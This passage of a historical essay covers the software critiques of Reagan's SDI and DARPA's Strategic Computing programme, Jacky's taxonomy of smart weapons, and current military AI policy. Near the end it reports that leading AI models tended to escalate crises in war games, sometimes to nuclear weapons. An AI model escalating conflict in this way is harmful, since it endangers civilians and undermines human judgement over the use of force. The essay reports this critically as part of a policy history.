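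The argument has some force, since Soviet generals would have been as unsure as American ones whether the software would work. But it is a case for a more modest programme than the one Reagan had announced. If the shield only added to an attacker's doubts, the United States would still have to rely on its own missiles, as Parnas said. Worden also set a higher standard at Stanford, where he said that SDIO would consider deployment only if the system could keep working when components failed, survive a direct attack and destroy warheads for less than it cost the Soviet Union to add or protect them. Someone would have had to judge whether the software met that standard before it had been used in a war.

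Cohen and Seitz (1986) tried to avoid arguing about strategy in *Star Wars Software*, their reply to Lin and Parnas in Science. They said that their report covered only technical and management questions and used the word "deterrence" just three times. That is a weak argument, because the report also discussed how good the system had to be, and the standard it set amounts to deterrence: no Soviet planner should be reasonably assured of a successful attack.

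### The verdict from Congress, and the end of SDI

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was closer to the critics' view. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, published in May 1988, it found a "significant probability" that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real war. By catastrophic it meant a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance. OTA accepted that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable, but only after extensive use and modification. Parnas had given Buchsbaum essentially the same answer.

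Some newspapers overstated the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. As the Heritage Foundation rightly complained, OTA had meant only that the probability of such a failure was large enough to take seriously. The foundation's claim that most critics assumed a centralised system was weaker, because Parnas had told the Senate in 1985 that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs.

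The critics' clearest influence was on SDIO's thinking. They appear in the minutes of an August 1985 panel meeting as an unpaid "red team", a group that looks for a plan's weak points. Seitz gave his colleagues a critical paper by Greg Nelson and David Redell, and the Eastport group thanked Parnas by name in its report. SDIO then adopted the decentralised approach, according to the Heritage Foundation. It might have done so anyway, because the Fletcher team had already asked how well weapons could choose targets using only local data.

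Slayton later compared the physicists and the computer experts in the book *Arguments that Count*. According to a review in Physics World, the software arguments "began to register" with the Reagan administration when Parnas resigned. But the administration continued the program, and Congress was still paying for SDI years later. The United States never built the system, so no one found out whether its software would have worked.

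In January 2025, President Donald Trump revived the idea of interceptors in orbit when he ordered the missile defence later named Golden Dome. Its programmers have much better tools for checking proofs by computer than McCarthy had, but they will still need a specification that covers what an attacker might do.

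## Why did Jacky and CPSR oppose research on AI weapons?

CPSR found Strategic Computing harder to oppose than SDI. Its members could argue that nobody would ever be able to trust a missile defence. But under Strategic Computing, DARPA was also offering to pay for faster chips, parallel computers and programs that understood speech, which most computer scientists wanted anyway. Finn and DuPont write that the group opposed such funding "uneasily". Its members worried most about how DARPA meant to use the results.

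### What DARPA promised

*Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for the programme, includes a story about a recent war in which one side had a radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, which owned the same radar, sent its aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's computer jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. Programmers at home then took several days to write and deliver a fix for this simple change of tactics.

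DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to such surprises in the field. It had high hopes for "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The rules might describe, for example, exactly how a person uses a map and landmarks to find the way through a city. DARPA said these programs could explain their reasoning, and that people could update the rules quickly when conditions changed.

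Each of the plan's three applications was for a different armed service:

- The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that carried all its computers on board. According to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, the plan called for it to drive on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. Off the road it was to manage 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989.
- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" to help pilots who had more information coming in than they could absorb.
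- The Navy would get a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier's group of ships. It would forecast likely events, suggest courses of action and explain its reasons.

The last two would advise people, but DARPA also anticipated completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles capable of "complex, far-ranging reconnaissance and ...".

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The three applications were to get only $48 million of that $295 million, about a sixth. More than half was for general research on chips, computers and artificial intelligence. But the applications mattered more than their budget suggests, because DARPA had chosen them to "pull" the research along. Each required abilities that did not yet exist, and DARPA set dates for demonstrating them.

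### CPSR's first answer

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied in their 1984 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and again in Communications of the ACM in February 1985, with an assessment that Computers and People reprinted that year. In the assessment, they objected to relying on artificial intelligence for critical decisions in war. They accepted that it was an important technology and did not object to the basic research or to military projects as such.

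They thought DARPA's reasoning was circular. Battles had become so fast that commanders needed computers, but computers could not cope with the unexpected, so commanders had to rely on people. People could not keep up without computers, so DARPA proposed better computers. The critics pointed out that earlier military technology had created much of the problem. They suspected that in some circumstances neither people nor machines could decide reliably.

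Their evidence came from the missile-warning system. Besides the failed chip of June 1980, they listed false alarms set off by a moonrise, a flock of geese and a training tape that an operator had loaded on the wrong drive. Each time, people had enough time to use their judgement and did so.

The authors argued that nobody can list in advance everything a program will need to know, so improving one to recognise a flock of geese would not solve the problem. When you give a friend directions to your house, you don't explain what to do about fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. Your friend can draw on a lifetime of experience, and neither of you knows which part of it will matter. They wrote that expert systems of the time did not have "the common sense of even a small child".

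This is a strong argument against letting a computer start a nuclear war, but a much weaker one against the pilot's associate, whose advice a pilot could ignore. The authors also overstated what DARPA had said. They wrote that DARPA meant automatic systems to control strategic weapons, but the passage they quoted was about shooting down incoming missiles.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had given Jacky and CPSR reason to worry. At a Senate hearing on space weapons in April 1984, Senator Joseph Biden began a question by supposing that the President made a mistake. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake", Cooper said. Biden replied that he was now convinced Cooper should not be running the programme.

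The authors also blamed their own profession. Researchers seeking funding had promised things they could not deliver, such as fully automatic translation, which many people in the 1950s had expected soon. When a program failed to "understand" or "reason", its makers tended to redefine the word.

### The patron and its scientists

In part of his 1987 chapter in *Computers in Battle*, Jacky discussed how computer scientists had defended Strategic Computing. According to his summary, he began with a short history of DARPA and its central role in launching American computer science, then turned to the tensions that arose when this "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research became militant and politicized". He also reported criticism of the programme and the Defense Department's "blustering" replies. He accused the programme's "apologists among the computer scientists" of "rationalizations,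 evasions, and misdirections".

Other accounts support what Jacky says about funding. Mark Stefik's *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985) calls DARPA the largest single funder of computer science in the United States, though the field received only about a tenth of the agency's budget. *Computing, research, and war*, an article in Communications of the ACM, says that military support for artificial intelligence began around 1960 and that the armed forces did not tie this research to specific products until the 1980s.

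*A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) explains the politics more clearly. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance the whole technology and let uses follow, while Cooper wanted to start from specific military uses, partly because Congress had made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. Cooper's approach won, and DARPA rewrote a May 1983 draft to reflect it.

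This history makes Jacky's charge against the scientists seem a little harsh. If DARPA emphasised weapons partly to please Congress, and spent most of the early money on general research, then a scientist could honestly believe that the work was not mainly about weapons. But anyone who read the plan knew what DARPA hoped to build with the results. Jacky's summary is on a web page he last revised in 2023, so its wording may be sharper than the chapter's. In 1989 he recommended the book to a military discussion group as "quite partisan" but "extremely thoroughly researched".

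### Three kinds of weapon

Jacky's most careful discussion of the weapons themselves is in a message that Neumann (1987) published in *RISKS DIGEST 4.64*. Jacky complained that a recent U.S. News & World Report cover story on "smart" weapons did not make clear which weapons already existed, and that it blurred three categories. He distinguished them by who selects the target and who guides the weapon to it.

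| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Who or what guides the weapon | Jacky's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-guided | A soldier | A soldier | TOW anti-tank missile, laser-guided bombs |
| "Fire and forget" | A soldier | The weapon | HARM and AMRAAM missiles |
| Autonomous | The weapon | The weapon | A bomb that looks for bridges, SADARM |

Jacky thought that precision-guided weapons often worked well, although the soldier firing one might have to stay exposed to enemy fire until it hit. Fire-and-forget weapons avoid this danger but are harder to build. The most effective ones seemed to need a target that emitted a detectable signal, such as the radar transmitters that HARM homes in on. He doubted AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that would let a pilot fire and turn away, because he remembered hearing for years that the project was in trouble. The missile entered service in 1991.

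Jacky had "a lot of trouble" with autonomous weapons. A missile that a pilot has aimed at an aircraft only has to keep following it, whereas an autonomous weapon has to determine whether an object is a target at all. The magazine described a bomb that would fly a planned route until it detected something matching a simple stick-figure picture of a target, such as a railway bridge. From what he knew of image recognition, Jacky did not think this was feasible. He wondered whether the reporter had misunderstood a speculative document like DARPA's plan.

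SADARM seemed further along. An artillery shell would release small munitions that drifted down on parachutes, searching the ground with radar and heat sensors for the "telltale signatures" of self-propelled guns. If a munition found a gun, it would fire a metal slug through the gun's thin roof. Jacky asked how well these signatures could distinguish one vehicle from another, such as a tank from a truck or jeep. SADARM doesn't fit his third category perfectly, since the gunners would still choose the area it searched.

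Jacky also disliked how the magazine had balanced a supporter who said the weapons would be effective against a critic who said they might not be. He thought that "it ought to be possible to design tests that determine these things", which might show that one side was right. This position was more open-minded than the title of his later web page, "Against artificial intelligence in weapons", suggests, because a weapon could pass the tests. As with SDI, though, tests would miss tactics that nobody had thought of.

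### The case for the programme

Jacky praised the magazine for explaining why the armed forces wanted such weapons. The number of young men West Germany could draft would fall by nearly half by 1994, and no American president could expect to bring back the draft. NATO therefore could not match the Soviet Union's numbers. Former Secretary of Defense Harold Brown said, "We've got to choose quality over quantity".

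DARPA's managers similarly argued that better weapons against massed forces would make a major war less likely, and that the research would create new civilian industries. Many in Washington feared that Japan, which had announced its own artificial intelligence programme in 1982, would overtake the United States. DARPA also agreed with Jacky about tests, at least in principle. It wanted applications that would test the technology at a realistic scale, since methods that work in a laboratory often fail on larger problems.

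Stefik worked at Xerox PARC, where CPSR had begun. In *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, he judged the programme "basically sound" and ambitious, with some problems of definition and perhaps too tight a schedule. The schedule was a serious weakness because each application depended on advances in vision, speech and computing power that DARPA had assigned to particular years, so one late breakthrough could delay everything that relied on it.

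### What came of it

Jacky assessed the land vehicle in January 1989. He remembered a plan for it to cross open country at about 40 km/h by that year, but the actual target was 10 km/h, so he made the failure look worse than it was. Even so, in the trials he had read about, the vehicle moved along a prepared track at only a couple of kilometres an hour, and it ran off the road at its first press demonstration. Jacky admitted that he had seen little news of the vehicle since those trials. He also reported that Rod Brooks, an MIT robotics expert, had told a 1987 conference that researchers outside the programme were doing better work on robotic vehicles for less money. The National Academies' history is more favourable and describes the vehicle as the next major advance in getting robots to move about outdoors.

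*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the whole programme. DARPA commissioned the two historians and later withdrew its funding. They had insisted from the start on reaching their own conclusions. They found that when the programme ended in 1993, it had not achieved the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised, and its parts did not connect into the system that its managers had imagined. But they credited it with "some remarkable technological successes", and many of its veterans believed that it had made a historic contribution to computing.

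According to Salisbury, speech recognition and language understanding did well and moved into both military and commercial use. Vision programs improved at particular tasks, but one written for driving could not be adapted to factory work. DARPA never got the general-purpose expert system that many of its other plans depended on. Budget cuts after 1985 made these problems worse, and by 1990 DARPA's original goals for artificial intelligence had disappeared.

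These results support CPSR's doubts about expert systems, but they also support the scientists who expected useful research from the programme. It produced useful speech recognition, although it never produced the autonomous attack vehicles.

### Which objections have lasted?

Jacky's doubts about image recognition no longer hold. Klare recounts in *AI Goes to War* (2026) that the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for signs of enemy hideouts. The software now helps identify people and places to attack. DARPA has since developed software that lets groups of drones find, identify and attack targets on their own within preset rules. The comparison with a small child is also out of date, because current AI models can answer everyday questions for which nobody wrote any rules. But they still make things up, and Klare reports that leading models tended to escalate crises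 in war games, sometimes to the use of nuclear weapons. CPSR's broader warning about unforeseen situations therefore still applies.

Jacky's demand for tests never depended on how good the technology was. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, reports in *Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. *When algorithms go to war*, a joint report by Privacy International and the Dutch peace group PAX, says that armies are trying out increasingly autonomous weapons in actual wars. Combat shows whether a weapon hits things, but it is a poor way to find out whether the weapon can tell a tank from a civilian truck, because people may die when it can't.

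The argument over who sets the limits on military AI has moved from researchers to companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials answered that humans would always oversee unmanned weapons, but that no company could restrict how the Pentagon used AI. Amodei reportedly did not object to Claude helping to shoot down missiles in a nuclear war, which is close to the use CPSR had feared most. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase many analysts think gives the armed services too much leeway. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that United Nations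 discussions of autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. The United States, Israel and Russia have opposed a binding ban.
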